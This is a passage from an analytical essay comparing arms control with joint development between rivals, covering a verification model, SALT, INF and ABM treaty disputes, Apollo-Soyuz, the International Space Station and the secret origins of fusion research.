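*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*N* − *P*) − *k*

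The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating, because B forfeits the benefits of the deal if A detects the arming, or if the arming succeeds and becomes obvious. The right side is what B can expect to gain. If satellites and spies make *τ* high enough, the two states need no inspectors, and this is the only condition the deal must meet.

If they do need inspectors, the deal must also meet a security requirement:

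(1 + *δC*) + (*δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*F*] − *k*) ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

The first bracket is the value to A of its best way of betraying B, which is to take everything in dispute for one period and then start a conflict. That conflict is worth *C* to A because of what its inspectors have learned. The second bracket is the value to B of its best way to leave the deal openly, which is to expel the inspectors and arm. *F* is B's position if that attempt fails. The right side is the value of everything in dispute over all time. If the two brackets add up to more than the right side, no division can keep both states in the deal.

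Here is an example with invented numbers. Let *δ* = 0.9, so that the total to share is 10, and let *λ* = 0.2, *k* = 0.3, *N* = 8 and *F* = 3. Without inspectors, a conflict would be worth 6 to A and 3 to B. These values shift to 6.2 and 2.8 if inspectors learn little beyond what the treaty requires, and to 7 and 2 if they learn a lot. Conflict wastes 1 in every case, so *S* = 1.

| | Satellites only | Inspectors who learn little else | Inspectors who learn a lot |
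|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection (*τ*) | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| B's expected loss from cheating | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B's expected gain from cheating | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Value of both exits, out of 10 | Not needed | 9.88 | 10.60 |
| Is a deal possible? | No | Yes | No |

Cheating benefits the cheater if satellites are the only means of monitoring. Inspections remove that benefit (right-hand column), but the deal still fails because A would rather use what it has learned from them than keep its word. B can foresee this and refuses the inspectors, which makes it look to an outsider as if B has something to hide.

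The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can move from the right-hand column to the middle one. Its missiles travelled on mobile launchers that were hard to track by satellite, so each side needed inspectors. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, since Soviet inspectors could have walked through their most sensitive factories. In the second round the United States proposed intrusive inspections of a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing details of permitted missiles.

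SALT I also fits the theory. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, but a similar deal succeeded in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to count missile silos without the other country's permission.

The theory is harder to test than these cases suggest. Coe and Vaynman judge how dangerous openness was partly from what officials believed, and in Moscow those beliefs changed after Gorbachev took power. His colleagues decided that the armed forces opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A leader who wants an agreement may find reasons to think inspection is safe. Vaynman has since given politics more weight, arguing in a 2026 book that changes of leadership and social unrest can create the uncertainty that makes agreements possible.

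### Whether joint development avoids the cost

A joint project seems at first to avoid this problem, because the partners can build a new laboratory that contains no old secrets and show each other only what they bring to it. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safest where a site holds few other secrets, and a new laboratory meets that condition about as well as any site could.

But a joint laboratory does not show what each partner is doing at home. If the fear is that a rival has a secret programme, the partners still need inspectors in each other's national laboratories, with all the exposure that this involves. A joint project without such inspection avoids that exposure but leaves open whether either partner has a secret programme.

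Joint development also gives each partner technical knowledge that could help it cheat. Unlike inspectors, partners come for this knowledge, so a sensor like the one at the INF factory cannot keep it from them. In the model, the knowledge raises *λ*, because a state that has learned to make something in the shared laboratory is more likely to succeed in making it secretly elsewhere. In the middle column of the example, raising *λ* from 20% to 25% lifts B's expected gain from cheating to 0.87, while the expected loss stays at 0.83, so the deal no longer works.

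Joint development of a dangerous technology therefore exposes rivals to the risks of openness earlier than arms control does, and those risks are probably greater. If neither side could use the technology against the other, the added risk is close to zero.

Dual-use technologies make both arms control and joint development harder. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) look at how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and at how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely if the uses look alike, which exposes much else if the technology is widespread.

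### Disputes about words

The arms talks produced many of the arguments about words that Drexler described. In ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III* (2016), an oral history by diplomats, Maynard Glitman, who led the American INF delegation, recalled having to defend word usage. But it matters more whether the trouble lay in the language or in what each side wanted.

In English, "control" means having power over something, while the Russian *kontrol* usually means checking or inspection. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the United Nations in 1959 that he opposed control without disarmament, he meant that foreigners should not inspect arsenals that nobody was reducing. A listener who knew only the English word could have misunderstood him. A good interpreter could easily explain the difference, but the objection would remain because it is the same worry about openness that Coe and Vaynman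 describe.

From the start, the dispute about "heavy" missiles came from conflicting interests rather than a misunderstanding of the word. SALT I barred converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it did not define "heavy". In a formal statement printed in NTI's *SALT I*, the American delegation regretted that the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition and announced its own. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced.

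Numerical limits helped, though less than one might expect. In 1972 the two sides agreed that the dimensions of missile silos must not be "significantly increased", and then defined this as an increase of more than 10–15%. This still left doubt about how much a silo's volume could grow, because a silo 15% deeper has 15% more volume, one 15% wider has about 32% more, and one that is both has about 52% more. SALT II removed the doubt by limiting the increase in volume to 32%.

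SALT II also let each side test and deploy one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or the weight it could carry differed by more than 5% from an existing one. The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its new type and then tested the SS-25, which it called a modernised version of the old SS-13. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges* reported that the American defence secretary called the SS-25 an "unquestionable violation". Although the rule was numerical, the two sides still argued over the measurements. According to *SALT Shakers*, a press article of the time, the Reagan administration complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting the test data needed to check them.

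The biggest dispute about wording was mostly among Americans. The 1972 ABM Treaty banned the development and testing of space-based missile defences. It defined an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Under the traditional reading, "currently" merely introduced examples. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a "broad" reading, under which the testing ban covered only the technologies of 1972 and the United States could test lasers and other new devices in space. Several of the treaty's American negotiators rejected the broad reading, as did influential senators.

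In *Letter from Steve Symms to the President* (1985), Symms, a Republican senator, interpreted the treaty more loosely for the United States than for the Soviet Union. He praised a colleague for defending the president's "fully justifiable" reading, but accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty with its anti-aircraft missiles.

Drexler was therefore right about the incentive to twist words, but he gave too much weight to the difference between languages. Officials in Washington could disagree for years about an English text that Americans had helped to write. Mathematics does not remove the incentive. If the partners in a joint project want it to work, the project might suffer less from this incentive, because engineers find out quickly whether two parts fit.

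### Paying for consent at home

The evidence better supports Drexler's claim about domestic politics. SALT II divided Washington for most of 1979. Critics objected that it left the Soviet Union with its heavy missiles and that the United States could not check Soviet compliance, especially after the Iranian revolution closed American listening posts near Soviet test sites. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee endorsed the treaty by only nine votes to six, and ratification needed two-thirds of the full Senate. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the debate before the full Senate voted, so nobody knows whether the treaty would have passed. Both governments said they would observe it anyway.

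To win support, presidents offered the armed forces new weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff backed SALT I on the understanding that the United States would keep modernising, and the Nixon administration asked Congress for money for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. In the SALT II talks, Carter first proposed banning all new intercontinental missiles. According to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, another press article, the Soviets refused, and the two sides agreed to allow one new missile each, which let the United States go ahead with its planned MX. Carter approved full development of the MX the same month he signed the treaty. Thirty years later, President Obama promised about $85 billion for nuclear weapons facilities while New START was before the Senate.

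These bargains weaken Drexler's contrast, because American presidents made arms control create projects too. As a result, the treaties restrained less, and some of the weapons they helped fund became the subject of later talks.

Coe and Vaynman think the domestic quarrels result from the problem of openness, because hawks would have less to object to if inspectors could go everywhere. That explanation fits the complaints about verifying SALT II better than it fits the bargains, since a new bomber doesn't reassure anyone about Soviet cheating.

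### A shared technical language

Arms control also had its own engineers and mathematicians. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the ABM Treaty to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what to do about it. Its members included physicists who had worked on wartime weapons and economists who used game theory. Around 1960 they developed the idea that missile defences could make both sides less safe, because each side would answer the other's defences with more missiles. The American government adopted the idea as a basis for negotiation, and it spread to the Soviet Union, partly through meetings of scientists.

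The argument against missile defence spread slowly. When American officials put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he was indignant that anyone should object to defence, but his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty five years later. In Adler's account, arms control took about a decade to produce a shared language, whereas Drexler treated such a language as an advantage that engineers on a joint project have from the first day.

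*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives another explanation for the treaty. It shows that the Nixon administration pursued several aims at once, including military advantage. Congress was reluctant to fund a large American missile defence, so the treaty limited the Soviet one in exchange for a system the United States might never have built. Both explanations may be true, since experts can work out the terms of an agreement that governments want for their own reasons.

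A technical language also has limits. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and agreed within two months on a system for detecting nuclear tests. Their governments then argued for five years about how many inspections to allow each year, and in 1963 they banned only the tests they could detect without inspections. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, so arms control eventually required some joint technical work too.

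### Weapons destroyed

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by June 1991, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, while no joint project of the Cold War eliminated any. Downs and his colleagues suspected that many treaties mostly require what states would have done anyway, and the SALT agreements fit that description fairly well. SALT I let both sides add submarine missiles if they retired older ones, and American forces were already below the SALT II ceiling. The INF Treaty fits it much less well, because both countries were still deploying the missiles while they negotiated.

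The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. Gorbachev may have stopped regarding these missiles as critical before he gave them up. Even so, a treaty eliminated weapons that each side had feared, and inspectors confirmed that they were gone.

The largest cuts came with hardly any negotiation. In 1984 Kenneth Adelman, the head of the American arms control agency, had proposed "arms control without agreements", in which each side would take a step and expect the other to follow. The New York Review essay dismissed this as "pie-in-the-sky". On 27 September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw almost all its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied with similar promises eight days later. The two countries removed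 an estimated 5,000 American and 13,000 Soviet warheads from their deployed forces.

This was quicker than any treaty and probably any joint project. The essay had also raised the question of how to check such promises, but nobody ever arranged a way to check them. The United States still does not know how fully Russia kept its side. The Defense Department estimates that Russia has roughly 1,900 of these weapons.

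## Joint spaceflight from Apollo-Soyuz to the International Space Station

At their Moscow summit in May 1972, two days before they signed SALT I, the American and Soviet governments agreed to dock two spacecraft in orbit. Their crews did so three years later, and the flight became Drexler's leading example of joint work. The two countries have been trying to cooperate in space for more than sixty years, through détente (the easing of tension from about 1969 to 1979) and some of the worst periods in their relations. This record can help show whether joint work improves relations or merely follows them.

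### Offers that came to little

Before 1970, American presidents made most of the offers to cooperate in space, and Soviet leaders turned most of them down. In June 1961, soon after committing the United States to landing on the Moon, President Kennedy met Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna and suggested that the two countries go together. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), Khrushchev reportedly said no, then said "Why not?", and then insisted that disarmament had to come first.

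Kennedy's staff kept looking for smaller joint projects. A February 1962 note attached to the U.S. State Department's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 129* urged NASA to "go a little out of their way to find good projects". By the end of the year, Hugh Dryden of NASA and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had agreed that the two sides would exchange weather-satellite data over a dedicated line between Washington and Moscow, study the Earth's magnetic field and experiment with satellite communications. The two sides later added a joint book on space medicine.

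The results were poor, according to *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a chapter of *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985) by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The weather data arrived late and were worse than the Americans had expected. The Soviets received signals through the American satellite but declined to transmit any. The book took more than ten years. Dryden thought Soviet secrecy had prevented anything better. The Soviet Union did not separate its civilian and military space programmes, so its scientists had little they could freely share.

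Kennedy repeated the Moon offer at the United Nations on 20 September 1963. *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963) reported that the Soviet delegates seemed delighted and that Andrei Gromyko, by then foreign minister, called the speech "very good". But according to Smithsonian Magazine, the Soviet press ignored the idea and officials in Moscow did not comment. Americans were sharply divided, and *Rolling the dice on Apollo*, in The Space Review, describes a backlash among Kennedy's own supporters in Congress.

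In the same speech, Kennedy accepted a Soviet proposal to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons aboard spacecraft, which allows a rare direct comparison between arms control and joint development. The General Assembly endorsed such a ban within a month, and the two governments made it binding in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The joint Moon flight never reached negotiations. Arms control was clearly easier in this case, but the ban also required little of either country, since neither had put nuclear weapons in orbit. A joint Moon flight would have required both to open up the rocket programmes on which they had staked their prestige.

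### The agreement to dock

By 1970 Americans had walked on the Moon and the SALT talks had begun. On 31 July that year Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, wrote to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, proposing talks on docking gear that would fit both countries' spacecraft and would let either country rescue the other's crews. Keldysh replied on 23 September, and engineers met in Moscow a month later, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

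In January 1971 NASA proposed testing the new gear on existing spacecraft, and on 24 May 1972 President Nixon and Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, signed an agreement that committed both countries to a test flight in 1975. According to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the project (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers had warned the NASA delegation that the Soviets would talk at length and then "break our hearts" by refusing to cooperate.

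The docking agreement took 22 months from Paine's letter to the signing, compared with 30 months for SALT I. The two negotiations involved the same governments and ended in the same week, so Drexler's claim that joint projects are at least as easy to arrange as arms control holds for this pair. But the docking agreement did not limit either side's weapons or require inspectors.

It is not certain why Moscow agreed. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* gives several explanations without choosing between them. Soviet crews had apparently failed to dock in 1968 and 1969, so the engineers may have wanted technical help. The leadership may have wanted to improve its image, and Soviet writers credited better relations between the two countries. Politics was probably decisive, because Moscow had turned down or ignored many kinds of American proposals in the 1960s, when relations were worse.

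Soyuz took off from Kazakhstan on 15 July 1975 with Alexei Leonov and Valery Kubasov aboard. Apollo followed about seven and a half hours later with Thomas Stafford, Donald Slayton and Vance Brand. The two spacecraft docked on 17 July, 225 kilometres above the Earth. The crews spent nearly two days visiting each other and carrying out five joint experiments while millions of people watched on television. The project cost NASA $214.2 million. NASA also used a spacecraft and a rocket left over from the Moon programme, together worth $100 million. The Soviet government never published its costs.

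### Making the spacecraft fit

In earlier docking systems, one craft carried a probe and the other a socket to receive it, so two craft with the same equipment could not dock. American and Soviet engineers wanted a design that would work between any two craft and let either one take the active role. Caldwell Johnson presented an early American version in October 1970, and Vladimir Syromyatnikov led the Soviet team.

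In the final design, each craft had a ring with guide plates around its edge. The active craft pushed its ring forward, and the plates on the two rings slid between one another and aligned the two craft. Latches then caught, and the active craft pulled its ring back, drawing the two together until hooks locked them and seals made the joint airtight. Apollo was the active craft for the first docking, on 17 July, and Soyuz for the second, two days later.

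The arrangement suited two governments that cared about status because, as The Space Review points out, neither craft was "superior" by design. It also limited what they had to share. Each country built its own, quite different mechanism to a common standard for the surfaces where the two would meet, so NASA did not need to know how a Soviet factory made its half.

The engineers dealt with other differences in the same way:

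| Difference | Agreed solution |
|---|---|
| Apollo's crew breathed oxygen at low pressure, and the Soyuz crew breathed ordinary air | NASA built an airlock to go between the craft, and the Soviet side lowered the pressure in Soyuz |
| The two craft used different radio frequencies | NASA lent the Soviet side Apollo transceivers, and built a radio on the Soviet frequency for Apollo |
| Soyuz could stay in orbit for about five days, and Apollo for up to fourteen | Soyuz went first, with a second Soyuz in reserve, and Apollo had three chances to follow |
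| NASA trusted a single well-made valve on its air vents, and the Soviet side wanted a spare | NASA changed its design |

One of these solutions dealt with air pressure. A cosmonaut who moved straight from ordinary air into the lower pressure of Apollo would have risked the bends, the illness that divers get when they surface too fast. The airlock let people adjust, but this took time, so Soviet engineers arranged for Soyuz to let out air in orbit. On a rehearsal flight in December 1974, the crew reduced the pressure to 510 millimetres of mercury, about two-thirds of the pressure at sea level.

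Five working groups, each with a Soviet and an American chairman, handled the flight plan, guidance, docking gear, communications and life support. They recorded each point of contact between the craft in a document that both sides signed. They tested two-fifths-scale models of the docking gear, then the gear itself. *The Partnership* lists more than two dozen joint meetings between October 1970 and May 1975.

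Contact between the two sides did not stay quite as narrow as the engineers had hoped, because safety gave NASA a reason to ask questions that went beyond the docking standard and the Soviet side a reason to answer them. In June 1971, three cosmonauts had died when their craft, Soyuz 11, lost its air on the way home. NASA would not send Americans into a Soyuz without understanding what had gone wrong, and for some time its engineers did not know the cause. Konstantin Bushuyev, the Soviet director of the project, explained the accident at a review in Moscow in October 1973.

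### How far engineering was a common language

The detailed account in *The Partnership* of the July 1972 meetings in Houston partly supports Drexler's claim about the shared language of engineers. Pete Frank, who led the American side of the flight-planning group, complained in his notes that nobody could finish anything quickly. He wrote that saying something in Russian took about twice as long as in English, that explaining jargon took a lot of time, and that "translations cannot be trusted". R. H. Dietz, who led the communications group, found that written words caused many difficulties, whereas a picture or diagram usually brought "immediate understanding".

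But a diagram helps only if people know what it shows. Before the same meetings, the Soviet side sent its first drawing of the Soyuz life-support system, which included bottles of oxygen and nitrogen that earlier craft had not carried. The Americans asked whether the drawing showed the present system or a proposal for the future. The two Soviet specialists present could not say, because the man who knew had not come to Houston. The Americans learned much later that Soyuz carried no bottled gas.

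In another case, the two sides disagreed about launch order because nobody had mentioned that the Soviets planned to have a backup Soyuz. The Americans wanted Apollo to go up first because it could wait longer in orbit. The Soviet side insisted on launching Soyuz first and argued for hours without giving a reason the Americans could follow. That evening an American engineer, Clarke Covington, asked an interpreter to read out a Soviet proposal that existed only in Russian. Late in the night they reached a passage about a second Soyuz, which would stand ready in case the first came down before Apollo could reach it. Covington thought the interpreter had made a mistake and asked to hear it again. With a spare Soyuz available, the Americans no longer had a reason to launch Apollo first. The Soviet side readily confirmed the plan the next morning, and nobody in Houston ever learned why it had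 not come up before.

Glynn Lunney, the American director of the project, compared the early confusion to working with a new contractor who does not yet know how NASA does things. On that view, the confusion came less from the language barrier than from habits that each organisation took for granted. It eased with practice. The Soviet docking team began to prepare its papers in Russian and English, and the crews learned each other's languages and trained together in both countries.

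NASA found Soviet secrecy harder to get used to. The Soviets offered to tell NASA about the December 1974 rehearsal flight five days in advance, but only if NASA kept the news from the press until the launch. NASA did not want to hide a joint activity from American reporters, so it asked not to be told in advance. Lunney learned of the launch by telephone afterward.

The last chapter of *The Partnership* compares the project with SALT. The arms talks had vaguer goals and no deadline, whereas Apollo-Soyuz had a single goal and a date. Once the two sides had agreed to fly in July 1975, the work of preparing the hardware made it hard for either government to stall. This is an advantage of joint projects that Drexler only touched on when he wrote about visible results. It depends, though, on both governments wanting to finish the project. A deadline in the SALT talks would have put pressure on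 whichever side cared more about reaching an agreement.

### What the Soviet Union could have learned

Some critics called the Apollo-Soyuz flight a "costly space circus", and others thought it had given away American technology. NASA's engineers answered that there was little worth taking. Apollo was already out of date, and its successor, the Space Shuttle, would carry newer radios than the transceivers NASA had lent. A Soviet team that opened one of the lent transceivers could not have manufactured the components inside. Christopher Kraft, who ran the space centre in Houston, thought NASA's management of large programmes was the most useful thing on show, and he doubted that Soviet organisations could copy it. He added that NASA had learned things about the Soviet programme that it would probably not have found out otherwise.

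NASA was defending its own project, but some outsiders agreed. In 1980 the Congressional Research Service found no evidence that joint space work had harmed either side. Other experts believed that the Soviet Union had gained valuable information about command and control and about running very complex systems. The Office of Technology Assessment reported both opinions in 1985 without settling the matter.

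Even if NASA was entirely right, its answer does not apply to more dangerous technologies. NASA could safely show the Soviet Union how Apollo worked because it was about to stop using Apollo. Rivals that jointly developed their most advanced weapons-related technology could not rely on it being obsolete.

The Soviet Union wanted Western technology. France expelled 47 Soviet technology spies in 1983, and two years later French intelligence leaked secret Soviet documents that showed how widely Soviet agencies were spying on Western industry, above all on aircraft makers. This was ordinary espionage and does not prove that joint projects leaked technology. But French officials admitted to the Office of Technology Assessment that the Soviet side probably gained some know-how from joint space work too, for example from French data processing. The office also concluded that Soviet planners saw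 cooperation as an effective way to gather intelligence.

France tried to control the leakage rather than stop the projects. A committee drawn from several ministries reviewed each proposal, and engineers could seal sensitive equipment in protective packaging. Officials briefed scientists on what not to reveal and warned them that the separation between the civilian and military Soviet programmes was a "myth". French officials were confident that nothing of military significance had got through, partly because they counted only technology with a direct military use as sensitive. The United States also counted dual-use technology, so the two governments could have disagreed about whether the same exchange had leaked anything.

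American controls also made cooperation harder. In the mid-1980s a few American scientists contributed to Vega, a Soviet mission to Venus and Halley's Comet. They told the office that getting approval from agencies in Washington had been like finding their way through a maze, although their proposals gave away very little and the agencies eventually approved all of them.

### The plans that followed

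In May 1977 the two governments renewed their space agreement for five years, and NASA and the Soviet Academy agreed to study two larger projects. In one, an American Shuttle would visit a Soviet Salyut space station. In the other, the two countries would build an international station, perhaps with others. The Shuttle flight made technical sense because Salyut could stay in orbit for years and the Shuttle could bring people and heavy supplies. The planners assumed the flight would take place in 1981.

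Whelan (1982), in *Soviet Attitude Toward International Cooperation in Space*, describes how the plan for another joint mission failed. Specialists met in Moscow in November 1977, where the Soviet side presented 11 ideas for the mission. They were due to meet again in the United States in April 1978, but the American government asked for a postponement so that its agencies could review the matter, and the meeting never took place. The White House had begun to doubt whether it wanted to be seen in another costly spectacle with the Soviet Union while criticising Soviet human rights abuses. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any prospect of reviving the plan. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, the United States let the space agreement expire in 1982 as part of its sanctions against the Soviet Union.

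The joint flight had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which Whelan treats as the turning point for space cooperation in general. In February 1980 the head of NASA told senators that the working groups had been inactive for more than a year and a half, which means they stopped work in about the middle of 1978. The two governments were still negotiating SALT II at that time. When relations began to worsen, Washington suspended the joint project first and continued the arms talks.

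That is a problem for Drexler's argument. An arms agreement limits something that each side fears, so a government that walks away from the talks may harm its own security, whereas a joint flight is optional. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that governments like to cancel such projects in protest because the effect is immediate, while the losses are hard to measure and come later. The office found little sign that cancelling them changed Soviet behaviour. It also found that cooperation is much easier to stop than to restart.

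More broadly, the office found that space cooperation had usually followed good relations, and it saw "no evidence from past experience" of any far-reaching effect on foreign policy. In the years around Apollo-Soyuz, the Soviet Union also began a second series of anti-satellite weapons tests. Space became a place of both cooperation and conflict, though some people had expected only one or the other. Relations might have been worse without the flight, as its supporters argued, but nobody can test that.

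Some smaller projects survived. Soviet satellites carried American biology experiments in 1979 and 1983. The two countries also kept running a satellite system with Canada and France to find ships and aircraft in distress, and in October 1984 the four governments extended it for several years. The Soviet Vega spacecraft carried three American instruments, supplied through German and Hungarian partners, though the Soviet press denied or ignored the American contribution. These projects were cheap and attracted little attention, and several involved other countries, so neither superpower had much to gain by publicly cancelling them.

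### France's steadier approach

France had worked with the Soviet space programme since 1966, and it continued to do so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the declaration of martial law in Poland. In 1982, the year the US-Soviet space agreement lapsed, Jean-Loup Chrétien flew to the Salyut 7 station with a Soviet crew. Many French scientists objected to the flight because of the Soviet government's treatment of dissidents. The French government went ahead but curtailed some joint work in other fields, such as nuclear physics.

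French officials gave the Office of Technology Assessment practical reasons for continuing to cooperate with the Soviet Union in space. France had no crewed spacecraft of its own and less money than the superpowers. A French newspaper estimated that one joint astronomy satellite would cost France about 80 million francs, compared with at least 400 million to build it alone. Working with both superpowers also kept France from depending on either. The officials thought that ending small scientific projects would hurt French science and matter little to the Soviet government.

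France's experience shows that a government can shield joint work from politics if it wants to, but not that such work changes a partner. The office found no evidence that the French approach had influenced Soviet conduct any better than the American one. French officials also warned Americans against copying them. They said that anything the two superpowers did together would carry far more political weight, so they advised the United States to start with small scientific projects. A medium-sized country working with a superpower also worries less about relative gains, because it does not expect to match its partner.

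### Bringing Russia into the space station

By the time the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States had spent years planning a space station with Europe, Japan and Canada. In 1993 it invited Russia, which had long experience of living in orbit, to join. The House of Representatives had come within one vote of cancelling the station that June. The two countries first practised on Mir, the Russian station, where seven Americans lived between 1995 and 1998 and the Shuttle docked nine times. Hackaday's *The Apollo-Soyuz Legacy Lives On, Fifty Years Later* (2025) recounts that the Shuttle used a later version of the Apollo-Soyuz docking mechanism, and that the partners also used docking gear from that line on the new station.

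The American government also had reasons to cooperate that had little to do with space, described in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995). NASA planned to buy nearly $650 million of Russian goods and services between 1994 and 1997, by far the largest transfer of American public money to Russia at the time. The purchases would give work at home to Russian engineers, some of whom might otherwise have taken their skills to countries trying to build missiles and weapons of mass destruction.

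The purchases were also meant to keep Russia within the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement in which supplier countries restrict their missile exports. In 1993, after American pressure, Russia gave up a plan to sell India the technology to make a type of rocket engine. Joint development and arms control worked together in this case, because money from the joint project helped secure Russia's promise to restrict exports.

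The payment gave the United States less control than it had hoped for. In 2000, Congress was worried that Russian organisations were helping Iran with missiles, so it restricted NASA's payments to Russia for the station until the president could certify that the help had stopped. In 2005 it made an exception because NASA was about to depend on Russian craft to carry its astronauts, and the United States could not easily punish Russia without grounding its own crews.

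The office had warned that Russia's parts were on the station's "critical path", meaning that the project could not be completed without them, and that the United States could do little to make up for a delay. The Russian module that housed the first crews reached orbit in July 2000, about two years late, mostly because the Russian government was short of money. The first crew moved in that November.

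### The station in 2014 and 2022

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but made an exception for the station. NASA had retired the Shuttle in 2011, so astronauts could reach the station only on Russian Soyuz craft. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, mocked this dependence by suggesting that the Americans use a trampoline. NASA kept buying Soyuz seats, and Americans and Russians continued to fly together.

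Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test of the partnership. Rogozin, who by then ran the Russian space agency, threatened to end it. In July his successor announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024. But that same month the two agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members, and before the end of the year an American flew on a Soyuz and a Russian flew on an American spacecraft. In 2023 Russia committed to the station until 2028.

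The division of work between the partners helps to explain why neither left. The American side provides most of the electricity and the gyroscopes that hold the station steady. Russian engines do most of the boosting that keeps it from sinking towards the Earth, although American cargo craft can now do some of this. A partner that left would have damaged something it had spent decades building. The dependence on Russian parts, which looked like a weakness in 1995, later made the partnership hard to break.

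Joint projects that were easier to leave ended quickly. In March 2022 the European Space Agency suspended its Mars rover project with Russia, though the rover was due to launch that September on a Russian rocket and land on a Russian platform. Europe could replace both, but doing so would delay the mission by several years. The planned Shuttle-Salyut flight was even easier to drop in 1978, when it consisted of two working groups and some proposals.

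Unlike the 1975 docking, the station is therefore an example of a large joint project that continued while relations were very bad. This weakens the idea that rivals can work together only when they are getting on, but it does not support the hope that working together makes them friendlier. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, and the debris forced the station's crew, including two Russians, to shelter in their spacecraft. Russia invaded Ukraine three months later.

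The International Space Station is nearing its end. Russia has committed to it until 2028 and the other partners until 2030. In 2024 NASA hired the American company SpaceX to build a craft that will push the station down into the ocean. Russia agreed in 2021 to build a research base on the Moon with China, while the United States leads a separate Moon programme with its allies.

### China's exclusion

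China was never a partner in the station. Since 2011, an American law known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with the Chinese government or Chinese companies unless Congress authorises it. Congress has kept renewing the rule. Later versions allow exceptions if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that an activity would not pass on technology that matters to national or economic security and would not involve officials implicated in human rights abuses.

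China built its own station, Tiangong, and has had crews there since 2021, so the ban did not keep China out of orbit. It may still have kept some American know-how out of Chinese hands, but it also deprived NASA of the kind of inside view that Kraft thought the agency had gained from Apollo-Soyuz.

The United States used the overlap between space rockets and missiles as an argument both for admitting Russia and for excluding China. Russia already built missiles as powerful as America's, so the main worry in 1993 was that its engineers would teach other countries to build them. Congress feared that China could still learn about missiles by working with the United States in space.

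## Fusion research from secret programmes to ITER

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually of hydrogen, into heavier ones and releases energy. It happens in the Sun and in hydrogen bombs. In the early 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each had a secret programme to produce controlled fusion. The United States and Russia are now building ITER, a very large fusion experiment in southern France, with China, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. ITER originally stood for International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor.

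Governments first wanted controlled fusion partly because it could produce material for bombs. If it was still dangerous when the rivals began to share it, it resembles the technologies Drexler had in mind more closely than a docking mechanism does.

### A source of bomb material

*On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) reports that both superpowers started their fusion programmes mainly to keep up in weapons. Fusing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, releases neutrons that can be used to make material for nuclear weapons. Uranium placed around the reactor absorbs some of the neutrons and turns into plutonium, thorium turns into uranium-233, and lithium yields the tritium used in hydrogen bombs. In 1951 Andrei Sakharov, who was also working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, calculated that a ring-shaped reactor about 28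 metres across could produce up to 100 grams of tritium or about 8 kilograms of uranium-233 a day, the latter roughly enough for one bomb.

According to the Department of Energy, American secrecy law covered "the production of fissionable material" as well as weapons, so it applied to a strong source of neutrons whatever the builders intended. The physicist John Lawson recalled in a booklet by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008) that British fusion experiments were also secret because they could have been used to make fissile material.

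Each government also feared that someone else would achieve controlled fusion first. On 25 March 1951 President Perón of Argentina announced that a physicist working for him had done so. The claim was false, but it sped up a Soviet decision that had been pending for months, and Stalin approved the fusion programme on 5 May. The American government signed its first fusion contract, with Princeton University, in July. Soviet secrecy was so strict that even top-secret reports used code words, and "high-temperature plasma in a magnetic field" became "high-altitude goo in a jet".

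### How the secrecy ended

Early in 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic project, proposed that his government declassify fusion research. That April he accompanied Nikita Khrushchev to Britain and lectured at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. He described Soviet attempts to heat a gas by passing a huge current through it, and invited British physicists to visit his laboratories. ITER's historians found no document that explains why he did it. They think he probably believed that fusion was too hard for one country, and that he liked showing his hosts that Soviet science was as advanced as theirs.

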